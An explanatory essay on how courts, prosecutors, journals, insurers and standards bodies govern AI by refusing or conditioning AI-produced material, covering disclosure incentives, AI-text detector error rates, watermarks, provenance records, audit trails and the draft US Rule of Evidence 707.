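# How courts, prosecutors, journals, insurers and standards bodies govern AI by refusing its outputs

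## Who the gatekeepers are and what they refuse

In September 2024 the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office, which covers the Seattle area, told local police that it would not accept reports written with the help of AI. Its memo, which GeekWire obtained through a public records request, cited an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. The office was the first U.S. prosecutor's office to publicly announce such a refusal, according to Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025).

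The office has no power over the companies that make AI writing tools. Vendors could keep selling them, and officers could keep using them for other things. But a police report written with them would no longer serve its purpose of supporting a criminal case. Institutions with this kind of power are *downstream gatekeepers*. They control entry to something people need, such as a trial record, a journal or an insurance policy, and set conditions on AI-produced material. The legal term *admissibility rule* fits all their rules on whether, and on what conditions, to accept material, not only the rules of courts.

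In *upstream regulation*, the more familiar approach, legislators place legal duties on the companies that develop AI models. The duties apply before or at release, as many of those in the EU's AI Act do. Gatekeepers seldom deal with developers. They deal with *deployers*, the people and organisations that put an AI tool to use, such as a police department or a law firm. Any influence gatekeepers have on developers therefore comes through what deployers are willing to buy.

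### From the developer to the gate

A police report illustrates the chain from developer to gatekeeper. A developer trains a model, and a vendor, sometimes the same company, builds a product on it. Axon, a maker of police equipment, sells Draft One, which turns body-camera audio into a draft narrative. The police department in Gilbert, Arizona, which began using Draft One in autumn 2025, is the deployer (Focal News, *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance*, 2026). The officer who edits and signs the draft is the user. The report then goes to the gatekeepers: a judicial officer who decides whether there is probable cause for the charges, a prosecutor who decides whether to pursue them, and perhaps a trial court.

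The chain is often shorter. A scientist who pays for a chatbot and drafts a paper with it is both deployer and user. The roles still matter because the law divides responsibility between them. According to *Beyond accuracy* (2026), EU rules make the deployer responsible for its use of a system and the provider (roughly, the company that supplies it) responsible for the system's conformity.

Five kinds of gatekeeper act at different points and hold back different things.

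| Gatekeeper | When it acts | What it withholds | Source of its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | When a party offers the material, from the first hearing to sentencing, and again on appeal | Admission, or weight | Law |
| Prosecutor | After police submit a report | Prosecution on the strength of that report | Law |
| Journal | At submission, and after publication by retraction | Publication | Contract and editorial discretion |
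| Insurer | When it writes or renews a policy, and when a claim arrives | Cover | Contract |
| Standards body | When a firm seeks a certificate, often before it has produced anything | Certification | Voluntary, until a law or a buyer requires the certificate |

Courts can refuse AI output even after sentencing. In September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals ordered a new sentencing in a manslaughter case because the judge had considered an AI-generated video in which the dead victim appeared to address the court. ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) mentions that ruling but is mainly about a drunk-driving case that went wrong at the first hearing.

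Courts, prosecutors and journals usually have the AI-produced document in front of them. Insurers and certifiers mostly judge the firm that uses AI, based on its habits and paperwork, before any particular document exists. Standards bodies write the test and typically leave others to apply it. Under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, an accredited auditor assesses the organisation and grants or withholds the certificate. The AI risk framework of the US standards agency NIST is voluntary guidance with no certificate, as *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) points out. A body that issues only guidance has nothing to refuse, though another gatekeeper can make that guidance one of its own conditions.

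### Four responses and two tests

A gatekeeper that receives AI-produced material can respond in roughly four ways.

1. Refuse outright, as the King County prosecutors did. An insurer does the same for one kind of loss when it adds an exclusion endorsement, a clause that removes cover for that loss.
2. Accept if declared. A journal publishes the paper provided that the authors state which tool they used and for what. This is a *disclosure rule*.
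3. Accept if shown reliable. Many courts have long treated breath-alcohol machines this way: the reading comes in once the prosecution shows that police maintained the machine and used it properly.
4. Accept at a price. An insurer covers the firm that uses AI, but for a higher premium or up to a lower limit.

Some decisions fit more than one category. In the drunk-driving case, from November 2026, an Arizona state trooper's report ended with a note disclosing that an AI product called Truleo had helped generate it and stating that the content reflected the officer's own observations. The note did not specify how much of the account came from the AI. Daniel Fenzel, the judicial officer at the hearing, replied that he could not tell whether AI had written the factual allegations, in whole or in part, and that "the court is unable to determine probable cause at this time." He released the suspect,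 though the case could still go ahead.

In a second case, from Gilbert, Fenzel rejected a felony assault charge because the report gave too little information about whether the alleged victim had reason to fear imminent injury. He accepted the misdemeanour charges, but wrote that the evidence carried limited weight because the officer had said little about what the AI contributed.

On November 10, two days before the Gilbert arrest, the Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which covers Phoenix and Gilbert, emailed police a draft disclosure. In it, the officer would state that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid", that every fact came from the officer's own investigation, and that AI played no part in determining probable cause. The officer would be vouching for how the report was produced as well as declaring the use of AI, which moves the rule some distance from the second response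 towards the third.

The four responses rest on two different tests. An *origin test* depends on whether AI produced the material. A *reliability test* depends on whether the material, or the method behind it, can be shown to be sound, regardless of who or what produced it. The King County memo, which FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use* prints in full, contains a pure origin test: "All reports must be produced entirely by the authoring officer." This rule considers only who wrote the report, so it excludes even a flawless one if AI helped write it. The breath-alcohol rule is a reliability test, under which a judge considers whether the reading can be trusted, regardless of whether the machine contains AI.

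Origin tests and reliability tests are easy to confuse because people usually adopt an origin test for reasons of reliability. The King County prosecutors objected that Draft One kept no copy of its original draft and no count of its errors, so nobody could later establish whether a mistake was the officer's or the software's. They did not object to machines as such, and they hoped that AI-drafted reports could one day be trusted. A gatekeeper can still apply an origin test when it lacks the information to run a reliability test. The weak points of an origin test are that someone has to find out where the material came from and decide how much help from AI counts. The prosecutors acknowledged in the same memo that AI is already part of everyday products such as Google Translate and Adobe. An officer who puts a witness's words through a translation program has arguably had the assistance of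 AI.

A disclosure rule falls between the two tests. It requires people to say where the material came from, but acceptance does not depend on the answer, and the reader decides how much to trust it. Whether people answer truthfully depends on what they expect to happen if they do. In Arizona, the state lost its probable-cause finding because the trooper was candid.

### Why this counts as decentralized governance

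Governance is decentralized when many bodies each set rules for the part they control, and no central body assigns the parts or reconciles the rules. Courts, journals and insurers came to govern AI this way without being appointed to. They already decided what to accept, so when they began receiving AI-produced material, they had to decide what to do with it.

Public regulation of AI also rests on older institutions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) recorded 144 bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI, the kind of model that can do many different tasks. Four in five were older than their AI mandate, and nine were dedicated AI regulators. Eleven of the jurisdictions had set up an AI safety institute or something equivalent. These institutes measure and advise, but none has a duty to watch for breaches of the law's prohibitions.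 Downstream gatekeepers, by contrast, can impose consequences for AI use immediately but mostly cannot measure whether the AI is any good.

These gatekeepers can act alone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control over AI as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action while stopping still makes a difference. The paper focuses on frontier laboratories, where outside evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. It also reviews fifty older mechanisms of control, including the football referee and the automatic trading halt on stock exchanges, and finds that almost all began as one rule at one point, which one party adopted without waiting for the others. The prosecutor's memo fits that description, though stopping a document is a much smaller thing than stopping a laboratory.

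A gatekeeper acting alone governs only what is submitted to it. For example, a complaint accused a Seattle police sergeant of using AI to draft emails and internal reports of the kind police file about the use of force. The city's police watchdog concluded that the King County prosecutors' position did not apply, because this was not a criminal case.

Gatekeepers also do not know what other gatekeepers want. When the Maricopa prosecutors sent out their draft disclosure, they admitted that they did not yet know what judges wanted it to contain. Court systems are also moving at different speeds. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that a committee in the province has drafted civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text due in November 2026. In the United States, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking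 Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes a similar project as close to being shelved, partly because officials cannot settle on a definition of AI.

The term "gatekeeper" also covers quite different kinds of institution. Courts and prosecutors are public bodies with legal powers. A defendant cannot move the case to a friendlier court, and a police department cannot choose another prosecutor, though a court's refusal can normally be appealed. Journals and insurers act by contract. They may turn people away for almost any lawful reason, but those people may try another journal or insurer. A court's rule is therefore harder to avoid within its territory, while a private rule is effective only if enough competitors adopt something similar. The distinction can blur when a law requires firms to carry insurance or hold a certificate, because a private refusal then has the law behind it. *States,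 Markets, and Gatekeepers* uses the term "public-private gatekeeper" for international economic regimes in which the distinction more or less disappears.

### Kraakman's gatekeepers and other uses of the word

The legal idea of a gatekeeper is older than AI. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold someone liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor mainly profited from but could have prevented. His cases included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He called one version of this *gatekeeper liability*, which applies to private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoer. For example, a company that needs an accountant's signature on its books cannot easily publish false ones if the accountant refuses to sign. Kraakman contrasted gatekeepers, who prevent harm by declining to help, with whistleblowers,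 who prevent it by telling someone.

Later writers explained why an auditor would refuse a paying client. In the standard account, as Langenbucher summarises it, an auditor has less to gain from a fraud than the client does and more to lose, because its reputation is built up over many clients and one scandal can ruin it. The mechanism is strongest where the law requires the auditor's approval. It weakens when outsiders cannot observe the auditor's failures, when one client's fees outweigh the value of the auditor's reputation, or when the client can leave. Under a 2012 order from the US Federal Trade Commission, Facebook had to hire an outside auditor to certify its privacy practices. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign, and *The New Gatekeepers* observes that Facebook could respond by hiring a different auditor.

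Like Kraakman's gatekeepers, the downstream gatekeepers of AI get their power from withholding something that other people need. But courts and prosecutors, unlike Kraakman's gatekeepers, are not private parties. Kraakman was writing about a threat of liability that would push reluctant outsiders into refusing, whereas the King County prosecutors refused because bad reports would damage their own cases. AI's gatekeepers may also refuse work that involves no misconduct, such as a report that an officer wrote using Draft One with the department's permission.

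One warning from that literature does apply, at least to the private gatekeepers. *Reluctant Guardians* (2015) stresses that accountants, lawyers and bankers exist mainly to sell services and only incidentally to police anyone. Likewise, an insurer is trying to avoid losses it cannot price. If its exclusions make firms more careful with AI, that is a side effect that probably won't last once the insurer learns to price the risk.

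Two other uses of "gatekeeper" cause confusion. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that works alongside competition law, applies the term to very large online platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers, such as dominant app stores and search engines. The law aims to restrain these platforms. American regulators have sometimes instead made such firms enforce rules on others, for example by requiring Facebook to police the privacy practices of app developers. Both uses concern a large company's hold over a market, whether or not AI-produced material is involved.

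Langenbucher uses "AI gatekeepers" to mean firms and accredited bodies that check whether a company's AI complies with the law. They include established auditors and law firms, specialist start-ups, and publicly accredited bodies such as the "notified bodies" that assess products under the EU's AI Act. Langenbucher argues against making them strictly liable for their mistakes, as some scholars have proposed for auditors in financial markets. Concepts such as fairness have no settled definition for an auditor to apply, and the start-ups have little reputation to lose. These checkers examine the AI system, or the company's management of it, on behalf of the company that hired them. Their certificates become a downstream gate when someone else, such as an insurer or a public buyer, refuses to deal with a firm that lacks one.

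## How a refusal changes behaviour, and the problem of detection

The King County prosecutors can reject an officer's report, but they cannot watch the officer write it. Several things have to happen before their memo changes how people use AI, and the rule can fail at each step.

### From a rule to a different product

Users have to learn the rule and understand what it covers. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), which had eleven people sketch their own disclosure forms, participants were unsure which uses of AI they ought to declare. University students in *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use* (2026) said guidelines changed so fast that they could not tell what their institution allowed or how to report their AI use.

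A user who understands the rule then weighs the gain from the tool against the risk. The risk matters only if the user believes that detection is possible and that the penalty would hurt. The user may give up the tool, keep using it and declare it, or keep using it and hide the use.

A deployer changes what it buys only if refusals have consequences for it. A police department loses cases when a prosecutor sends reports back, so it has a reason to cancel a contract or switch products. A department-wide contract is also hard to hide from the local prosecutor, who can enforce the refusal against the department without checking reports for signs of AI. That kind of enforcement doesn't reach an officer who pastes notes into a chatbot on a personal phone. It also doesn't reach a scientist who pays for a chatbot subscription, because the scientist is both user and deployer and nobody else's budget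 is at stake.

Finally, a refusal changes a vendor's product only if the vendor loses enough sales to care and knows what change would win them back. King County prosecutors complained that Axon's Draft One kept no original draft, which Axon could fix, but they also demanded that officers write every report entirely themselves, which no change to the product could satisfy. Other vendors may profit from a flat refusal by helping users hide their use of AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing market for "humanizers", programs that reword AI text so that detection software misses it.

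### When hiding pays

The user's choice comes down to a simple inequality. Hidden use pays when the gain is greater than the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty:

G > p × S

Suppose that AI saves a lawyer $400 worth of work on a brief, and that the sanction for hidden use is $5,000, the amount a New York judge imposed in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) over invented precedents. The break-even chance of detection is 400 divided by 5,000, or 8%. At a 3% chance, the expected sanction is $150, so the lawyer comes out $250 ahead on average. At 10%, the expected sanction is $500, so the lawyer loses $100 on average. Doubling the sanction would halve the break-even point to 4%.

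The inequality applies to people who are tempted to break the rule. Few people work it out explicitly, and many would follow the rule even if nobody ever checked. The penalty can also include a lost client or a damaged reputation, which may matter more than the fine.

It also leaves out something important, which is that gatekeepers sometimes accuse innocent people. If an honest lawyer faces a chance q of a wrongful sanction, then following the rule has a cost too, and hiding pays when

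G > (p − q) × S

Suppose that detection catches 10% of hidden use but also leads to sanctions against 4% of honest lawyers. The deterrent is the difference, 6% of $5,000, or $300. Hiding is then profitable again, even though 10% seemed well above the break-even point. A penalty of any size deters nobody if honest people are sanctioned as often as cheats.

### What a disclosure rule adds

A disclosure rule lets the user keep the tool and accept the consequences of admitting it. Suppose the lawyer's client pays $250 less for the brief after learning about the AI. Declaring still leaves the lawyer $150 better off than doing the work by hand. Hiding the AI is more profitable than declaring it only if the expected sanction is below $250, which means a chance of detection below 5%. The disclosure rule therefore lowers the detection rate the court needs from 8% to 5%.

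This result depends on the $250 cost of admitting AI use. If admitting it cost nothing, even a tiny risk of detection would make hiding it pointless. If admitting it cost more than the $400 that the AI saves, no lawyer following this calculation would declare it, and the threshold would return to 8%. A stigma on disclosure therefore leads lawyers to hide their AI use even if the rule itself tolerates it.

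Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, work out the same choice formally for creators on platforms such as YouTube. In their model, AI work has quality v, and work that carries an AI label keeps only a fraction f of its value in viewers' eyes. A creator who hides AI use and escapes detection keeps the full v. A creator whom the platform detects pays the penalty S, and the value of the work falls to f × k × v, where k is an extra discount for having concealed it. Setting the two payoffs equal gives a cut-off:

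f* = [v − p(v + S)] / [v(1 − pk)]

Creators who use AI hide the fact if a label would leave their work with less than a fraction f* of its value, and otherwise they declare it. The paper's own illustrations use a detection accuracy of 60% and k = 0.8. With those values, and AI work as good as human work (v = 1), f* is 0.77 when there is no penalty, so anyone who expects a label to reduce the work's value by more than 23% hides the use of AI. A penalty worth 30% of the work's value lowers f* to 0.42, and a penalty worth two-thirds lowers it to zero, so everyone declares.

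The model also predicts that platforms will stop enforcing once AI work is good enough. A platform takes a share of the revenue, and penalties reduce the value of good material, so its most profitable penalty is then zero. Courts and prosecutors earn no such share, so the prediction does not apply to them, but it may well apply to a journal that charges authors to publish.

*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) argues that visible AI use erodes trust in the work and the person, and that even denying AI use can look suspicious. According to *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), disclosure damages a reputation immediately and stays on the scholarly record permanently, so the pressure to under-report is greatest for career-defining work. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) makes a similar point about freelancers, whose next job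 depends on public ratings. Instead of staying silent, some DAISY participants preferred to be vague, and one planned to "keep it high level". *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found a declaration of AI writing help in only 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023.

Good evidence from software engineering points the other way. An earlier experiment by Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated engineers as less competent when the engineers disclosed using AI. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) tested this again among people who use AI every day and found no such penalty, with enough precision to rule out one as large as Gai's. One explanation is familiarity, since even in Gai's data the 41% of reviewers who had adopted AI themselves showed almost no bias. The other is that the disclosure named a human author and described the AI as a tool, so it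 was clear who was responsible.

If the stigma comes from unfamiliarity with AI, it should fade and disclosure rules should work better with time. But Schilke and Reimann, whose experiments measured the loss of trust, expect from their data that the penalty will last. Familiarity might not have helped the Arizona trooper either, since a judge who uses AI daily could still want to know which sentences the trooper wrote.

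### Text classifiers

A declaration depends entirely on the honesty of the person making it, which is why participants in the DAISY study called it an "honour" system. Many gatekeepers have therefore turned to software. An AI-text classifier gives a document a score, and anything above a chosen threshold counts as AI-written. The classifier can flag human writing as AI (a *false positive*) or miss AI writing (a *false negative*). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

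Some classifiers measure *perplexity*, which is roughly how improbable each successive word is according to a language model. AI text tends to consist of probable words. Other classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of human and AI text. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested GPTZero, Pangram and Originality.ai in the versions available in June 2026. GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much it varies through the text, while Pangram is a trained network that does not use perplexity.

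The best detectors now do very well on clean tests. Epoch AI tested three detectors on 495 passages that people had written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. The detectors caught almost all text that a model wrote from a prompt of a few words. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested 1,992 human passages of six kinds, from news to résumés, and Pangram's false-positive rate was at most 1% for each kind. In *IdeaLens* (2026), a later version of Pangram flagged none of 10,000 web pages from 2019.

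Free detectors can wrongly flag a large share of human writing as AI-generated. An older open-source classifier in Jabarian and Imas's test flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the kind of text. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 open detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing service before ChatGPT existed. One flagged every manuscript and another flagged almost none. Part of that spread comes from the test, which applied a threshold of 0.5 to every detector without tuning, but a journal editor who trusts a free detector's default setting could make the same mistake.

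Users can evade detection in several ways. Epoch AI gave a model five passages by one author and had it write something new in that style. The detectors missed 10% to 18% of these imitations overall, and 24% to 29% of those in scientific writing. Karr and colleagues had a model rewrite 642 published abstracts, then ran the rewrites through Undetectable AI, a commercial humanizer. Pangram and GPTZero then missed more than 96% of them.

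That number will change, probably in both directions. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust against a different humanizer the year before, and they expected an arms race between detectors, models and humanizers. In *IdeaLens*, a range of attacks that included paraphrasing lowered the newer Pangram's detection rate by about five percentage points on average, and a small open model's by 43. A gatekeeper that adopts a detector would therefore have to recheck its accuracy every few months.

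Mixed human and AI writing is harder to classify, and it is the normal case. Karr and colleagues also asked a model only to improve the prose of each abstract. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither had flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013–15. The flags correctly identified text that a model had reworded, but they could not show whose ideas it contained, which is what most academic rules are about. Older open detectors often miss this kind of rewording. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which two of them caught 91–94% of directly generated text but only 15–31% of human text that a model had rewritten.

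The results from Karr and colleagues supply values for the inequality that includes false accusations. Under a rule that permits polishing, a writer who uses a humanizer and admits nothing has a less than 4% chance of being flagged, while a writer who does only what the rule allows has at least a 38% chance. If every flag led to the $5,000 sanction, the cheat would expect to lose less than $200 and the honest writer at least $1,900. Hopefully, real institutions do not punish every flag. The polishing in this experiment also went further than a grammar check, since the instructions asked for at least some changes and for prose that sounded more human. Even after a large discount for these differences, the honest writer would still expect to lose more than the cheat.

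Error rates also rise outside the laboratory. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used an open Pangram model set to flag 1% of human text on a benchmark. It flagged 4.5% of English-only control pages from the web and 28.5% of bilingual ones. These figures could be too high, since some control pages may have contained machine-made text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives in essays from before ChatGPT when only a firm "AI" verdict counted. For GPTZero, also counting "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts raised the rate about tenfold. A detector's error rate therefore depends heavily on which verdicts its user counts.

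### Wrongful flags of non-native writers

The best-known criticism of AI detectors is that they discriminate against people writing in a second language. It comes from a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, which *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes in detail. The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays by Chinese students for the TOEFL, an English proficiency test, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated and about 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

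All seven detectors wrongly flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, about 20%, as AI-written. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been at most 3%. Detectors built on similar principles share mistakes, so a gatekeeper cannot make an accusation safe just by checking with a second one.

The likely cause was perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. Writers with a small vocabulary choose common words, as language models do. That weakness is not universal. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, repeated the work in Czech and found that non-native writers produced less predictable text than native ones, because mistakes in Czech's complicated word endings made their words improbable. Three kinds of detector showed no systematic bias against them. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) cites later work in English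 with the same conclusion, that carefully built detectors need not be biased in this way.

The 61% figure comes from tests of 2023 detectors on English text, so it can't be taken as the current rate. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) still found that three popular tools disadvantaged non-native authors and certain disciplines. One reason is that people who write in a second language have more cause to ask AI to fix their prose, and current detectors pick up that polishing. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses a study of letters to a medical journal in which a detector judged 97–100% of the originals human, then flagged 75–85% of them after ChatGPT had polished them. The paper also points out that the study treated authors at American institutions as native speakers, which many are not, so its comparison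 of native and non-native speakers is unreliable.

### Why a good detector can make bad accusations

Even a detector with a low error rate can produce mostly wrong accusations if few of the documents it checks are AI-written. Suppose a journal bans AI-written papers and receives 1,000 submissions, 10 of which are AI-written. If its detector catches 90% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones, it will flag about 9 AI-written papers and 20 human-written ones.

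If 20% of 1,000 papers are AI-written, the detector catches 180 of those 200 and wrongly flags 16 of the 800 human papers, so about 8% of the 196 accusations are wrong. If only 2% are AI-written, the same detector catches 18 of 20 and wrongly flags about 20 of the other 980, so about 52% of the accusations are wrong.

The same arithmetic for other false-positive rates, always with 90% detection, gives these shares of wrong accusations:

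| Human papers wrongly flagged | If 20% of papers are AI-written | If 2% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 21% |
| 2% | 8% | 52% |
| 4.5% | 17% | 71% |
| 28.5% | 56% | 94% |

The top row is the strict limit that Jabarian and Imas propose as a "policy cap". The institution decides how many false accusations it can tolerate, then sets the threshold to match. Pangram was the only detector in their test that could meet a 0.5% cap and still catch AI text reliably. The bottom two rows use the error rates from the web-page study.

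When a rule leads people to submit fewer AI-written papers, each remaining accusation is more likely to be false, because AI-written papers make up a smaller share of those checked. Repeated checks also raise the risk for honest people. A student who hands in 20 essays, each with an independent 2% chance of a false flag, has about a one-in-three chance of being flagged at least once.

An accused writer also has little evidence to dispute, because nobody can check an AI detector's verdict against anything. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) points out that a plagiarism checker can show the passage a student copied, whereas an AI detector returns only a verdict and a probability.

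### Images, watermarks and signed records

Classifiers are no easier to rely on for photographs, sound and video. Maura Grossman co-directs a Canadian project to build a free tool that would help courts and people without lawyers spot AI-made evidence. Its prototype combines the votes of several detection algorithms. *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (Loriggio, 2026) reports that the prototype did well in the laboratory, but that the algorithms' results differed too much to help on the two occasions when Grossman tried it on real material. Part of the reason, Grossman says in EconoTimes' *Grossman Says Court AI Tool Failed to Produce Useful Results* (2026), is that files shared online get compressed or lose their metadata (the descriptive data stored with a file), and the original may no longer exist by the time of a hearing.

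Another approach is to mark AI output when a model produces it. A *watermark* is a signal inside the content itself. *AI Content Labeling Systems Face Their Biggest Test Yet* explains that Google's SynthID alters the pixels of an image or the waveform of a recording in ways that software can detect but people cannot. The signal should survive compression and cropping. In text, the model can favour certain words in a pattern that looks random to a reader but that software with the key can recognise.

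Watermarks identify only the output of vendors who choose to add them. Anyone running an open model on their own computer can leave them out, and rewording a text gradually removes its watermark. According to Chambers and Kelley, OpenAI has held back its text watermark, saying it feared stigmatising people who use AI to improve their English. OpenAI's video app Sora puts a visible logo on its clips, but services that remove the logo soon appeared, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database.

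*Signed provenance records* instead attach a history to the file. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and its records are called Content Credentials. A camera or editing program writes down where the file came from and what happened to it, then signs the record cryptographically. If someone later alters the file or the record, the signature no longer matches.

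A valid signature is strong evidence of where a file came from, though it cannot show that the scene in front of the camera was genuine. A missing signature is evidence of almost nothing, because taking a screenshot is enough to lose the record. The World Privacy Forum notes in its technical review that the C2PA standard was never meant for detecting deepfakes. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) complained that practically no photographs published online carried the data.

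Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, published 516 posts in a three-week audit and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content. In its March 2026 update, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised, according to the IPTC, a standards body for the news media. Meta does not seem to add Content Credentials to its AI images, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. The think tank RAND concluded in June 2026, as Make Influence reports, that the standard works only if every step from camera to screen supports it. Most platforms strip the provenance record when someone uploads a file. A court that receives a witness's phone video by way of two messaging apps will usually find no record to inspect.

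### Audit trails

An audit trail is the tool's record of what the AI wrote, what a person changed and when. It can show how much of the work the person did, which classifiers cannot determine. Karr and colleagues recommend this kind of evidence over detector scores: drafts, revision histories, declared AI use and the author's own explanation of the work.

The tool has to keep the record, which California now requires for AI-assisted police reports, and the deployer has to hand it over. Even a complete record covers only what happened inside that tool. A student can use a chatbot on a phone to write an essay, then retype it slowly into a word processor, and the revision history will look like honest work.

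Audit trails are therefore more useful for defending honest people than for catching dishonest ones. A writer wrongly flagged for using AI has good evidence if they can show three weeks of drafts. A gatekeeper could also require a trail with every submission, so that submitters have to prove how the work was made and the gatekeeper doesn't have to detect anything. That would suit a police department with one approved product much better than a journal whose authors use dozens.

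### Checking the output itself

A gatekeeper can also test the reliability of a document's contents, for example by checking whether a cited case exists. Anyone with access to a legal database can do this in a few minutes, and others can repeat the search with the same result. In a lawsuit, the opposing side has a strong incentive to check. The result doesn't depend on the brief's writing style, so wrongful accusations are rare.

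The lawyer in the earlier example stands to save $400 by using AI. If opposing lawyers look up the citations in only one brief out of five, filing an invented case carries a 20% risk of a $5,000 sanction, an expected cost of $1,000. Honest lawyers are almost never wrongly sanctioned, so following the rule avoids nearly all of that cost. The lawyer can spend, say, $100 worth of time looking up each case before filing and still save $300. The check changes how the lawyer uses AI but doesn't prevent its use. People get past a citation check by filing real citations, whereas they get past a classifier by disguising AI text.

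Some outputs are harder to check. Confirming that a case exists takes minutes, but confirming that it supports the argument means reading it. Software that checks a paper's statistics, images and references could save time. *Correction* (2025), which amends a review of such software, restates the review's conclusion that the tools are promising but not yet reliable enough for academic assessment. A police report could be checked against body-camera footage, but the footage takes time to watch and does not show everything the officer saw.

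How easily gatekeepers can check for violations largely determines which rules they can enforce. They can enforce a rule against false citations because a quick search reveals them, whoever wrote them. A rule based only on whether AI produced a document is hard to enforce, because a correct and well-disguised document shows no sign of a violation. Gatekeepers can then rely only on users' honesty, classifiers that may lead to false accusations, or pressure on deployers whose purchases are visible.

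## Court rules on AI output offered as evidence

A court can find out more about a document's origins than a journal or an insurer can. It can put a witness under oath, order a party to explain where a file came from, and exclude the file if the explanation is poor. Judges therefore rely less on detection software than other gatekeepers do, and more on rules about which side must prove what.

AI raises two separate questions in court. When both sides agree that a machine produced the material, such as a facial-recognition match, the judge has to decide whether the output is reliable. When one side presents a recording as real and the other suspects a deepfake, a realistic AI-generated fake, the judge has to decide whether the recording is authentic. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) calls the first kind of evidence acknowledged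 and the second unacknowledged.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the US Federal Rules of Evidence, has worked on both questions since 2023. It has a draft rule for each, numbered 707 and 901(c), but neither is in force. Many state courts model their rules on the federal ones, so the outcome also matters outside the federal courts.

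### Rule 702 and the witness who pressed the button

Under Federal Rule 702, a party offering expert testimony must first show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested factors for judges to consider, including whether anyone has tested the method and how often it produces errors. Some states instead use the older *Frye* test, which requires that specialists in the field generally accept the method. That test comes from a 1923 ruling that excluded evidence from an early lie detector.

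Rule 702 works reasonably well when an expert uses AI and then testifies. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* covers a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert had used ChatGPT to help create his report. The other side could question him about it, and the judge could apply Rule 702.

It is unclear whether Rule 702 applies when a party offers AI output without an expert witness. Suppose police copy a suspect's phone and run an AI tool over the messages to identify the suspect's closest associates. An analyst who understands the tool could present the result under Rule 702. But the prosecution could instead call the officer who ran the tool, who would offer no opinion and only report what appeared on the screen. The prosecution might not need a witness at all, because Rule 902(13) allows a party to authenticate computer output with a written certificate. Without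 Rule 702, the judge might require only some evidence that the system produces accurate results, which is a much lower standard.

At the committee's May 2026 meeting, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, said that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She said software that makes a plain copy of a phone may need no expert, but an AI tool that looks for patterns or infers relationships in the copy does an expert's work. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that a judge today could admit such a tool's conclusions through an ordinary witness without Rule 702 scrutiny.

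### The first version of Rule 707

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed closing the gap with a new rule. Amending Rule 702 seemed unattractive because the judiciary had just changed it in 2023 and a clause about machines would fit poorly in a general rule. In May 2025, the committee's *Report to the Standing Committee* recommended publishing a draft of Rule 707, and the judiciary did so that August.

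The published draft required "machine-generated" evidence to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if a party offered it without an expert and the same conclusion would have counted as expert testimony coming from a person. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments. Committee members said openly that publishing the rule did not mean they expected to adopt it. They wanted to hear from people in the field, including on whether anyone needed such a rule.

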